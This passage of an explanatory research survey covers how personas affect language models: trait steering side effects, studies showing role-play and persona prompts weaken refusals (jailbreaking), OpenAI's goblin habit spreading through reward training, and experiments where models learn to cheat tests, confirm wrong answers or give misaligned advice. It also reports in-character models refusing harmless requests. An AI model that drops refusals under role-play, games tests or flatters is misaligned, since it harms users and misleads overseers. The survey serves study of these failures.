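| Both, ordinary directions | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, separated directions | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy by 39 points also reduced warmth by 35 points, a far larger side effect than nervousness had on carelessness. The two-answer format may exaggerate the effect, because a small change in preference can flip many choices at once. Still, suppressing flattery to make a model franker may also make it colder.

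The side effect was also one-way, since adding warmth left sycophancy almost unchanged. The similarity score between two trait directions is the same whichever one comes first, so a developer can't use it to predict which trait will change the other.

Separating the directions recovered about 12 points of warmth without increasing sycophancy. Warmth still ended well below its starting level. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute this partly to a real connection between the two traits. Agreement may be part of what makes an answer feel warm.

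Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, had less success separating traits. They found that the directions for the Big Five traits lie largely in a small shared space. When they forced the directions to be independent, their control over agreeableness and openness dropped considerably. This can happen because, as in the bluntness example, removing the shared part of a direction weakens its effect. The shared part may also contain something the trait needs. Agreeableness is the most relevant trait here because someone who asks for bluntness is asking for less of it.

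The low spillover that Feng and colleagues found is compatible with the loss of control that Bhandari and colleagues reported. Both suggest that a developer who wants to raise one trait should usually leave its direction as it is, measure the side effects in the answers, and decide whether they matter. The case for separation is stronger when the developer wants to move two related traits in opposite directions, as with warmth and sycophancy, or with a House who is blunt but not contemptuous. The evidence for either policy is limited, because the figures for low spillover come from a few pairs of traits in one model, and the gain from separation comes mainly from one pair in another model.

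A less drastic approach is to train the directions in sequence, each on a model that the earlier ones have already shifted, so that it takes their effects into account. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports much less interference among the Big Five traits with this method, but does not test it on models with 70 billion parameters or more.

### Trait directions from 406 fictional characters

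One study, *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (Frising and Balcells, 2025), did build its directions from named fictional characters. It had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 characters, including Rick Sanchez, Ron Swanson and Severus Snape, but not House. The prompt gave only the character's name and the film, book or series, so the model had to supply the personality.

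In the model's answers, characters who share a trait can differ on a related one. As Tony Soprano, the mob boss from *The Sopranos*, the model strongly agreed that it insults people but disagreed that it feels little concern for others. As Logan Roy, the media tycoon from *Succession*, it strongly agreed that it feels little concern. Users may name either character because they want plain speaking, but they may get different amounts of sympathy with it. However, these are the model's descriptions of itself in character, which can be a poor guide to its behaviour.

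The researchers next gave the model its own explanations as character descriptions, without the characters' names, and recorded its activity as it answered ordinary questions. For each of the Big Five traits, they used regression to find the direction that best predicted the characters' scores. These directions were almost at right angles to one another, unlike those Feng and colleagues found.

Much of this difference probably comes from the method, so how close two traits appear inside a model depends partly on how researchers look for them. Subtracting one average from another keeps everything that differs between two sets of answers, including any carelessness that tends to accompany nervousness. A regression can give less weight to activity that several traits share. The variety of characters may help too, because including both Tony and Logan provides examples of insulting people with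 and without concern for others.

Steering along independent directions did not always control the model's behavior. Frising and Balcells asked the model to choose the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half typical of extraverts and half of introverts. Steering could move its choices from one extreme to the other. But when the system prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried. It had little effect on open-ended answers even without a description.

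If that were true in general, a developer could not use steering to remove House's contempt once his name was in the prompt. It isn't always true, because activation capping changed how Qwen and Llama behaved under persona prompts. Frising and Balcells added their direction only at the last piece of the input, whereas the cap applied to every piece of text the model read or wrote. A correction for contempt would probably also have to continue throughout House's answer.

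## Does playing a role weaken refusals?

Developers train chatbots to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud. Getting around that training is called jailbreaking, and role-play became a common way to do it. An instruction to stay in character competes with the training to decline, because a refusal in the Assistant's voice breaks the role. Developers can't simply train models to ignore such instructions, because they also want models to follow users' wishes and play parts well.

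A user might ask a model to play Dr House because they want blunt answers, with no intention of jailbreaking it. But if naming him also weakens refusals, and the user later asks about doubling a dose of painkillers, the model might give an answer that the Assistant would have withheld.

Playing a role might weaken refusals for two main reasons. The first is imported ethics, where the model answers because the character would. A villain should then weaken refusals a great deal, and a scrupulous character should leave them unchanged or even strengthen them. The second is general loosening, where any fiction moves the model away from the Assistant, the character that learned to refuse. In that case, a kindly character should weaken refusals about as much as a villain. If both explanations are right, every character will weaken refusals a little, and bad ones will weaken them more.

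### Twenty-five personalities on four models

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison. It uses 25 personality profiles based on the Big Five traits, none of them a fictional character. Ten set a single trait high or low, ten combined several traits, and four described psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and a mixture of them. The last, a neutral baseline, told the model that it was a balanced and helpful AI assistant.

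The researchers gave four open-weight models each profile as a prompt of about 50 words, then repeated this with five harmless sample exchanges added. They also steered the models towards every profile except the neutral one. They then sent about 380 harmful requests in eight areas, including medicine, finance and privacy, and a safety classifier marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The tests covered 5,568 combinations of model, profile, method, area and run. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for some profiles when the models had only the prompt.

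| Prompted profile | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral assistant | 3% | 11% | 3% | 4% |
| High agreeableness | 3% | 7% | 10% | 10% |
| High conscientiousness and agreeableness | 4% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| High extraversion | 6% | 19% | 12% | 12% |
| Low agreeableness | 11% | 21% | 41% | 48% |
| Low conscientiousness | 41% | 42% | 35% | 47% |
| Psychopathy | 28% | 53% | 38% | 48% |

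The profiles' risk rankings were largely similar across models, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.96. This favours the explanation that a model takes on the character's ethics along with the role, because the prompts follow the same pattern and differ mainly in the personality they describe. "Ethics" may be too narrow a word, though, since carelessness was about as risky as psychopathy but involves no ill will.

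In 94 of the 96 pairings of a model with a non-neutral profile, the model gave more unsafe answers than it did as the neutral assistant. High extraversion nearly doubled the rate of unsafe answers on Llama and Gemma and roughly tripled or quadrupled it on the Qwen models, even though an outgoing person has no obvious reason to help with fraud. The baseline prompt calls the model an AI assistant, while the published prompts for other profiles call it a person, so dropping the assistant role may be enough to make a model refuse less often. The effect was fairly small. High extraversion added 2 to 9 percentage points, compared with 31 to 43 for low conscientiousness.

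Of these traits, low agreeableness is closest to what a user wants from House. The narcissism prompt includes it and uses the words "cold, unkind, harsh". It was among the three riskiest profiles on both Qwen models, so asking for a harsh manner can weaken refusals even when the user names no character.

Some of the combined profiles are hard to trust, so the single-trait profiles are better evidence. "Calm Authority" combines high conscientiousness, high agreeableness and low neuroticism. Each trait was fairly safe alone, but together they produced unsafe answers 48 per cent of the time on Gemma. "Calm Manipulator" and "Psychopathy" have different published traits, but under steering their scores match to three decimal places on all four models. This suggests that the researchers did not run every profile exactly as published.

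The sample exchanges, in which the persona chats about everyday matters, restored many refusals on Gemma and Llama. The average rate of unsafe answers fell from 32 to 3 per cent on Gemma and from 17 to 6 per cent on Llama, but only from 25 to 23 and from 29 to 23 per cent on the Qwen models. Reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent unsafe answers either. Two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models gave them 22 and 23 per cent of the time with a persona prompt alone.

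### When steering reverses the ranking

On Llama, the profile with high conscientiousness and agreeableness was one of the safest when set by a prompt, with 4 per cent unsafe answers, but the most dangerous when set by steering, with 82 per cent. With low conscientiousness, the rate was 41 per cent when prompted and 30 per cent when steered. Across all the profiles, those that were safer when prompted tended to be less safe when steered, though the rank correlation of −0.37 could be due to chance.

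Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for weaker refusals. Earlier research had found that refusals depend on identifiable directions in a model's activity, similar to the directions for personality traits. On Llama, the direction for conscientiousness points slightly away from refusal, with a cosine similarity between −0.13 and −0.22 depending on the layer, so adding conscientiousness also subtracts a little refusal. Neuroticism is the only one of the five traits that points towards refusal (0.04 to 0.10). Conscientiousness may point away from refusal because conscientious people in the training text finish the tasks they are given, so its direction may reflect diligence more than moral restraint.

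The single-trait results on Llama allow a check. The researchers produced the low end of each trait by reversing the push toward the high end.

| Steered trait | Unsafe answers, high end | Unsafe answers, low end |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81% | 41% |
| Conscientiousness | 77% | 30% |
| Extraversion | 48% | 63% |
| Agreeableness | 72% | 45% |
| Neuroticism | 9% | 63% |

The geometry predicts which end is worse for four of the five traits, all but extraversion. But it can't explain why both ends of every trait were worse than the neutral assistant's 3 per cent, because if a push in one direction moves the model away from refusal, the opposite push should move it closer. Much of the damage may therefore come from disturbing Llama's activity in any direction. Random pushes of the same size would test this.

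The geometric account also doesn't hold for other models. In Qwen3.5 9B, all five traits point the same way relative to refusal as they do in Llama, but steering produced unsafe answers only 9 per cent of the time on average. On Gemma, every steered profile gave unsafe answers between 10 and 12 per cent of the time, about the same as the neutral assistant. However, the conscientious, agreeable profile was again the least safe on one of the two reasoning models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, where 60 per cent of its answers were unsafe.

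The researchers tested on Llama whether steering was simply a stronger treatment than prompting. They had a judge model rate the personality in answers to 50 everyday questions, and the steering strength that best matched the prompts was the one they had already used. They also tried five strengths on five of the profiles. At the weakest, steering produced fewer unsafe answers than prompting, but the ranking was still reversed. At every strength, the conscientious and agreeable profile was at least as risky as the careless one.

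These controls make it unlikely that steering strength alone explains the reversal on Llama. They are weaker evidence for Gemma and Qwen, where the researchers used the same nominal strength without matching it to the prompts. Steering may have looked harmless on those models because it was too weak to have much effect.

Typing a character's name is a form of prompting, so the results for prompts are a better guide than the steering results to how a model playing House would behave. The reversal matters to a developer who builds a personality by steering, because steering toward a pleasant-sounding trait can remove refusals, and the developer won't discover this by testing the equivalent prompt.

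### Characters on commercial platforms

Millions of people talk to characters on platforms such as character.ai and JanitorAI, where users write the characters themselves, many of them drawn from films, anime and other fiction. In *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Wei, Zhang and Tyson tested 16 of these platforms with 5,000 questions covering 16 kinds of harm. On each platform they chose the 100 most popular characters and 100 others, and asked each character 50 of the questions, starting a new chat every time.

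On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten general-purpose models. Even the safest platform had an unsafe rate of just under 39 per cent, while the least safe general-purpose model stayed below 25 per cent. Few of the characters' safe answers were refusals.

That gap reflects differences between the models as well as the effect of role-play. Many platforms run their own models, fine-tuned to stay in character and allow freer conversation, including sexual content. A fair test of role-play would compare the same model with and without a character.

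Comparing characters on the same platform removes much of this problem. Wei and colleagues subtracted each platform's average from its characters' scores and had a language model label the characters' features. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters gave unsafe answers about 13 percentage points more often than their platform's average, and for villains and members of criminal groups the gap was more than 15 points. Humble, optimistic and diplomatic characters were about 10 points below average. Characters who were the user's enemies were 8 points above average, and those who were the user's friends were 4 points below. A character's race made almost no difference.

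These differences are consistent with models taking on a character's ethics, but they are small compared with the gap between platforms and general-purpose models. A humble character on an average platform would still give unsafe answers about 55 per cent of the time, three times the rate of general-purpose models. Either the platforms' models rarely refuse even without a role, or playing any role makes them refuse less, and this study can't distinguish between the two. Its correlations may also have other causes. For example, people who write cruel characters may be more likely to write instructions that permit explicit content.

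House is a doctor, and doctors and nurses were among the ten safest occupations. But he is also misanthropic, arrogant, manipulative and reckless, and all four traits were among the ten least safe personality groups.

### Named heroes and villains

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each of the 95 English roles in RoleBench, the collection of named characters that includes House. The original model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests, and the copies refused 75 per cent on average. Refusal rates varied widely between characters. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer from *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5 per cent and Gaston's 44.7 per cent, while Queen Catherine's refused 94 per cent and Stephen Hawking's 88.9 per cent.

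The 70-point gap between Krueger and Queen Catherine is strong evidence that the choice of character matters. Even the better-behaved copies refused less often than the original model, but playing a character may not be the cause of that overall drop. Zhao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also weaken refusals.

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the share of a model's role-play training that came from 21 villains. As that share rose from zero to half, the model scored steadily lower on avoiding bias and offensive language and got better at reproducing characters' knowledge and style. They also argue that a villain is most dangerous when the request fits the villain's story, as when a user asks the Joker about explosives. If that is right, House's name would weaken refusals more for questions about drugs than about hacking.

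Fine-tuning is a much stronger intervention than a prompt. The best evidence on prompts that name fictional characters comes from *Persistent Personas*, which used system prompts to give seven models eight characters, each with a written description. At the start of a conversation, the models in character answered more harmful requests than without a persona. They also refused more harmless ones, which neither explanation straightforwardly predicts.

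Some of the replies suggest why. Gemini, playing Juno MacGuff, the sarcastic teenager from the film *Juno*, refused to give Minnie Mouse's home address because Juno wasn't "some Disney character's personal assistant". Without a persona, Gemini said where Minnie lives in the cartoons. Juno's refusal came from her attitude, not from safety concerns. When asked how to shoot a politician, Gemma, playing Michael Scott, took the question to mean exposing the politician's faults. A test that only counts refusals would score this answer as a failure, although it gives no help with violence.

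The models in character refused more harmful requests as the conversations grew longer, and after more than 100 rounds they were close to their ordinary behaviour. Gemma, playing the vampire Lestat, first answered a question about hurting someone and later refused the same question outright. In conversations that centred on the character, the models also refused harmless requests more often over time. The researchers added each test question to a scripted dialogue of interview questions or everyday tasks, so refusals may not recover when a user keeps pushing the story towards something harmful.

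### Recognising harm without refusing it

A model playing a role might answer a harmful request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm and answers anyway. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) examined the internal activity of four open-weight models to distinguish between these explanations. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and recorded the models' activity with and without a role-play setting.

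Without role-play, a model's internal activity differs clearly between harmful and harmless versions of a request, both where the model reads the request and where its answer is about to begin. In three models, when role-play had overturned a refusal, this difference was 75 to 80 per cent of its usual strength at the request but only 9 to 14 per cent at the start of the answer. When the model refused despite the role-play, 26 to 30 per cent remained at the start of the answer. The information about harm was therefore still present, but it had less influence on what the model did next.

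Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether this weakening causes the change in behaviour by altering the models' activity at the start of the answer to undo the effect of the role-play. Refusals returned, but some of the alterations also made the models refuse many harmless requests. Those alterations seem to have restored the tendency to refuse more than the ability to tell which requests to refuse.

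The pattern resembles the finding that a model playing Darwin still represents the ether as false while asserting that it exists. It also supports general loosening, because the persona description contributed less to the loss of refusals than the rest of the framing did. However, the framings were professional settings written to overturn refusals, and none included a famous character. They therefore show that a fictional frame can account for most of the loss of refusals, but not how House's name would affect the response to a sincere request for blunt advice.

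### Roles that strengthen refusals

Some roles make models safer, so a general loosening of refusals can't fully explain the effect of playing a role. *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment* (2026) gave models social roles such as mother or judge, on the theory that these roles carry values. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the share of DeepSeek-V3's answers that were unsafe fell from 81.4 to 3.6 per cent. The method also had critics in similar roles review and improve each answer, so the answering model's role can't account for the whole drop.

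Imported ethics may not explain weakened refusals, because models often don't adopt a character's ethics. *RoleCDE* (2026) put role-playing models in dilemmas where the role's values conflicted with ordinary morality, and found that they systematically chose the moral option. Yi and colleagues likewise found that models play villains poorly. But a model that plays a villain poorly can still stop refusing, since answering a harmful question doesn't require acting skill.

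The two explanations may overlap. In the tests by Deshpande and colleagues, businessperson personas made ChatGPT much more willing to answer requests for toxic material but only slightly more toxic. Answering a request for an opinion with a stock refusal is a habit of the Assistant that almost any human character lacks, even one who isn't especially wicked. Activation capping also fits this view, since it reduces harmful answers by holding a model's activity near the Assistant's.

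To test why playing House might weaken refusals, a tester could put borderline medical questions to a model playing House and to the same model playing Dr Watson, a law-abiding character who is also a famous fictional doctor. The tester could also ask the model the same questions with no role, only a request to be blunt. If both roles weakened refusals equally, the fiction would be the more likely cause. If only House did, and by more than the request for bluntness, the more likely cause would be his ethics. The questions should include harmless ones that sound dangerous, and the scoring should record whether an answer would really help someone do harm, because a refusal count alone wouldn't distinguish House giving a dangerous dose from House insulting the person who asked for it.

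## OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality: how one persona's habit spread to the whole model

Training a model to play a persona, unlike prompting it to, changes the model for everyone who uses it. In late 2025 and early 2026, training for an optional ChatGPT personality called Nerdy led OpenAI's models to mention goblins, even to users who had never chosen Nerdy.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), staff first saw the pattern in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, and staff were checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. This didn't seem alarming at the time, but a bigger rise with GPT-5.4 a few months later prompted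 a second investigation.

Most of the goblins turned out to come from Nerdy. When users selected this personality, ChatGPT received a system prompt describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who must "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The published parts of the prompt don't mention creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its "goblin" mentions. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate in all other answers:

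(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The other third of the mentions came from answers written without Nerdy, so the prompt could not be the whole explanation.

### From a reward to a habit

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One of OpenAI's scores was meant to encourage the Nerdy personality. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, answers with either word tended to get a higher Nerdy score.

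OpenAI describes a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. For example, two answers might explain a computer's memory problem equally well, but the one that blames a little goblin scores slightly higher. The model then uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to use the word in its next answers.

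A habit can spread beyond the persona it came from when developers reuse a model's answers as training data. OpenAI applied the Nerdy score only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but an answer that mentions a goblin can still end up in the training data for a later model. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

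A habit can also spread without any reuse, because the same internal numbers produce both Nerdy and ordinary answers. OpenAI tracked creature words during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. The rates could still be far apart. For instance, mentions might have doubled from 5 to 10 per cent of Nerdy answers and from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent of the others.

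This is good evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy, but it isn't conclusive, because anything else in training that favoured whimsical metaphors would also have raised both rates. Training the same model twice, once with the Nerdy score and once without, would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Getting rid of the goblins

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered them out of training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with Nerdy, goblins and gremlins appeared more often in its responses than in GPT-5.4's.

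For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a prompt instruction telling GPT-5.5 never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this instruction appeared twice. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins again.

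A habit that has spread from one persona to the whole model can be hard to reproduce on demand. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post, describes about an hour of testing five GPT models for mentions of goblins. When asked for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers. The post treats this as evidence against reward training as the cause and suggests that coding personas sometimes trigger the goblin mentions.

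OpenAI's training records are better evidence about the cause, and a one-word answer is too short for a metaphor. The test still suggests that the habit depended on the kind of conversation. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also quotes LM Arena, a chatbot comparison site, which saw the creature words in its own traffic and had not told the models to avoid them. So a tester who asks a few short questions could miss a habit that is obvious across many real conversations.

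### What Nerdy has in common with a named character

Nerdy is a described personality rather than a named character. The model could learn about Dr House from scripts and fan pages, but it had none about Nerdy. OpenAI also didn't compare the Nerdy prompt with a plain request to be playful, so some of the goblin mentions might come with any playful style. We therefore can't use the incident to work out how much a character's name adds. It does show that a style can bring a habit nobody requested, and that the habit can continue after the style is no longer in use.

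One user's prompt can't cause this kind of spread, but a developer could cause it by offering a House personality and rewarding answers that sound like him. If the scoring system gave slightly higher scores to contemptuous answers, users who hadn't chosen that personality might start to get them too.

Contempt would also be harder to trace. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary from May 2026, points out that people noticed the goblins because the habit was a single noun, which anyone can search for. A change in how confident a model sounds, or in how it frames an ambiguous question, can't be found that way. The commentary argues that undetected leaks are probably much more common than detected ones, which is plausible, though the goblin case alone isn't enough to show it.

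The spillover that Hunter and colleagues measured is a firmer reason to look for side effects, and they recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning. In one model, the general drift caused by training predicted the spillover from fine-tuning with a rank correlation of 0.58. So if a model became ruder after training on House, some of the rudeness might come from the training process rather than from the character.

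### Spread from one subject to another

Rewarded habits also spread between subjects without a persona. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model learned creative writing using only the scores of a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers people prefer. By the end, almost all its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the user had asked for. Habits also grew in the reasoning the model wrote before each story, though most reward models don't score such reasoning. At first, 1 per cent of this reasoning named the Reddit forum that the writing prompts came from, and this rose to 59 per cent.

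One might hope that gentler training would teach a persona without letting its habits spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested this by fine-tuning five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject and then measuring the same behaviour on others. The two rates followed a simple relation:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

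Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α were −0.3 and β were 0.6, to take invented values, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 per cent of the time would give unsafe DIY advice 62 per cent of the time. If weaker training cut the medical rate to 50 per cent, the DIY rate would fall to 38 per cent.

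Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties on large changes reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the behaviour. For unsafe advice, the choice of layers to update mattered more than these settings. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only three layers near the end of the model, β for medical to DIY advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 for three layers near the beginning. For flattery, the choice of layers hardly mattered, and the behaviour was about as common on new subjects as on the training subject.

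They didn't test a verbal tic like the goblins, so it's unclear which of the two such a tic would resemble. They also varied the subject of the question, whereas the goblin habit spread from one system prompt to others.

### When a habit stays with its persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (October 2026), Zhao, Wu and colleagues asked why a behaviour learned under one system prompt sometimes stays there and sometimes appears everywhere. They propose that a model has a default persona, the Assistant, which also influences its behaviour in every other role. More specific personas, such as a merchant or an angel, are "local". Training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default changes the default itself, so the behaviour spreads, while training under a prompt that brings out a distant persona mostly changes that local persona.

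A small experiment motivated the idea. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, with no system prompt, to accept harmful requests. When a system prompt then told it to refuse them, it still accepted 26.2 per cent, while the untrained model accepted none. In the opposite case, the untrained model accepted only 76.1 per cent when a prompt told it to accept everything. In both cases, the default persona's habits partly survived an instruction to do the opposite.

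To measure how far a behaviour spreads, Zhao and colleagues define narrowness:

Δ(s) = B(s; s) − average of B(o; s) over the other prompts o

Here s is the prompt used in training, and B(o; s) is how often the trained model shows the behaviour under prompt o. The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. For example, after being trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant.", Qwen3-4B mentioned them in 56.0 per cent of answers under that prompt and 39.4 per cent under the others, so its narrowness was 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 points. A score near zero means that the behaviour has spread widely, if the model learned it at all. A model that mentioned goblins 3 per cent of the time under the training prompt and 1 per cent elsewhere would score only 2 points, even though it had barely learned the behaviour.

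The main experiment used two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, with four behaviours and 15 training prompts, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. Besides mentioning goblins, the behaviours were:

- keeping mathematical reasoning short
- confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, after training on examples that praised users for right ones
- cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones

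The prompts included an angel, a secretary, a competitive person, a string of random characters and the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, but none named a fictional character.

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers recorded each model's internal activity under each prompt as it processed 10,000 passages of web text. They averaged the activity for each prompt and measured how far each average was from the default, using 1 minus the cosine similarity. Prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower behaviour. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in narrowness on Qwen and a third on Llama.

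Distance might also partly reflect how unusual a prompt is, since a string of random characters has no personality but can still push a model's activity away from the default. Zhao and colleagues use distance to rank training prompts, not to predict how far a given behaviour will spread.

### Where the behaviour depends on the prompt

The researchers next looked for the parts of the input that support a learned behaviour. They used activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's internal activity with another model's to see what changes. While the fine-tuned model read a question, they swapped in the untrained model's activity at one layer, either at the system prompt or at the markers that open the Assistant's turn, which are the same under every prompt.

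When the goblin habit had stayed with its training prompt, patching the system prompt removed much of it, and patching the turn markers did little. The reverse was true for the model trained as "a helpful assistant", where the habit had spread. In most models, cheating on programming tasks depended more on the turn markers. Patching them at layer 16 in the helpful-assistant version cut the cheating rate from 72 to 46 per cent. Across both behaviours, habits that spread less depended more on the system prompt.

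This fits the idea of a shared default persona, because the turn markers appear in every conversation, but it doesn't show that those positions contain a persona. A model could learn "mention a goblin whenever an answer begins" without any change of character, and patching would probably give the same result.

### How earlier training changes the spread

Zhao and colleagues also changed the models before training them, because correlation alone can't show that closeness to the default causes a behaviour to spread. In one test, they taught a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then taught it to do so again under another prompt. The table gives averages over three such prompts.

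| Training | Goblins under the second-stage prompt | Goblins under other prompts | Narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 40.2% | 46.4% | −6.2 |
| Second stage only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 63.4 |
| Both stages | 72.8% | 68.0% | 4.8 |

Part of the fall in narrowness is unsurprising, because nearly half of the answers under other prompts already mentioned goblins after the first stage. But the second stage raised that share by another 22 points, even though it had almost no effect outside its prompt when used alone. Training on goblins first also made a different behaviour, confirming wrong answers, spread more, with its narrowness falling from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The effect varied between pairs of behaviours.

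In a more direct test, the researchers trained models to answer web text under the Nerdy-like prompt as they would with no prompt. This removed 94 per cent of the prompt's distance from the default. When models then learned to cheat under that prompt, the cheating spread completely, with narrowness falling from 18.5 to −0.1 points. For confirming wrong answers, narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points. These results are better evidence that closeness to the default matters than the correlations are, and unusual wording can't explain them because the prompt's wording didn't change.

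Goblins were the exception. Their narrowness under the Nerdy-like prompt fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 points, so they remained mostly confined to that prompt even when its persona was very close to the default. The behaviour itself must also affect how far it spreads.

The first of those figures makes it harder to explain OpenAI's incident with this theory, because the goblin habit learned under the Nerdy-like prompt hardly spread at all. But OpenAI's models were much larger, they learned from rewards instead of sample answers, and some of their own answers went back into training. One possible explanation, based on the two-stage result, is that these reused answers taught the default Assistant a little creature talk, and later Nerdy training then spread the habit much further than it would have in a fresh model.

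Learning from rewards may also help a persona's habit spread. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming tasks with a loophole in the grading, under a prompt that called it an expert programmer. The model exploited the loophole in 49.8 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 53.6 per cent under a prompt that explicitly forbade doing so. Persona-preserving regularization, a penalty on changes to the default persona's answers, almost eliminated the cheating. But an expert programmer is probably similar to the default Assistant, so this test doesn't show how a habit rewarded in a less similar character would spread.

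Another test used a much stranger persona than a programmer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under one of four system prompts, then asked it general questions unrelated to finance.

| Training prompt | Misaligned answers under that prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy | 67.0% | 27.7% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
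| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |

Bad behaviour learned under the homunculus persona spread less than bad behaviour tied to a date or a code, but more than a quarter of the answers under other prompts were still misaligned. The same might be true of House. *The Assistant Axis* found that sarcastic and irreverent characters are far from the default persona, so habits learned while playing him should spread less than habits learned under a mild persona. Bad behaviour could still spread, especially if the developer's earlier training had brought House and the default persona closer together.

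Both models in these experiments are small by current standards, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and every persona came from a fixed system prompt. A user can also build up a character over many messages without naming it, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance from the default would predict how habits learned that way spread.

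## Training on stories: which characters' habits the Assistant picks up

A model can also pick up habits from characters it only writes about, unlike OpenAI's Nerdy, whose voice the model itself had to speak in. *Story Imprinting*, published in September 2026, fine-tuned models on short stories about people and then checked how the Assistant behaved in ordinary chats. The researchers gave some kinds of characters odd habits that don't normally go with their personalities, so they could trace each habit to its source. Nobody can trace habits this way with Dr House, because his bluntness and dishonesty always appear together in the text a model learns from.

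### Bees and crows

In each of the main stories, one person asks another for advice, and in half of them the person asking also forbids something. In one, a woman working out the shelf life of a lemon-tahini bowl tells a colleague not to use a contaminated dataset. He agrees, then remarks that crows take an interest in shiny wrappers when they store food. He still answers her questions, but he mentions crows in every reply from then on.

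Each experiment used 8,000 stories. A language model wrote the dialogue for each story and then added the narration. Half the stories had a helpful, polite adviser, and the other half had one with a contrasting manner, such as a dismissive one. When told not to do something, the helpful advisers started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also trained models with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn than the other.

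They fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, on stories, each presented as the Assistant's answer to a user who had asked for one. A second model then played a user who wanted help with everyday matters such as a barbecue or a new puppy. After two rounds of normal conversation, this user forbade something. A model judge counted a habit only if the animal kept coming up in later replies.

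The Assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 per cent. The researchers call this the affinity effect, because the Assistant more often copies characters that resemble it. They found it again when the other characters were sarcastic but gave correct advice, and when those characters sounded helpful but gave harmful advice. The gap was smallest, about 30 per cent compared with 20 per cent, when the other character was a polite person asking for help, so sharing the Assistant's role mattered as well as sharing its manner.

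The effect also appeared in GPT-4.1, at lower rates, and with different habits, such as talking like a pirate after an insult. It even appeared when the user forbade something in the first message, which never happened in the stories.

### When a request for sarcasm brings crows

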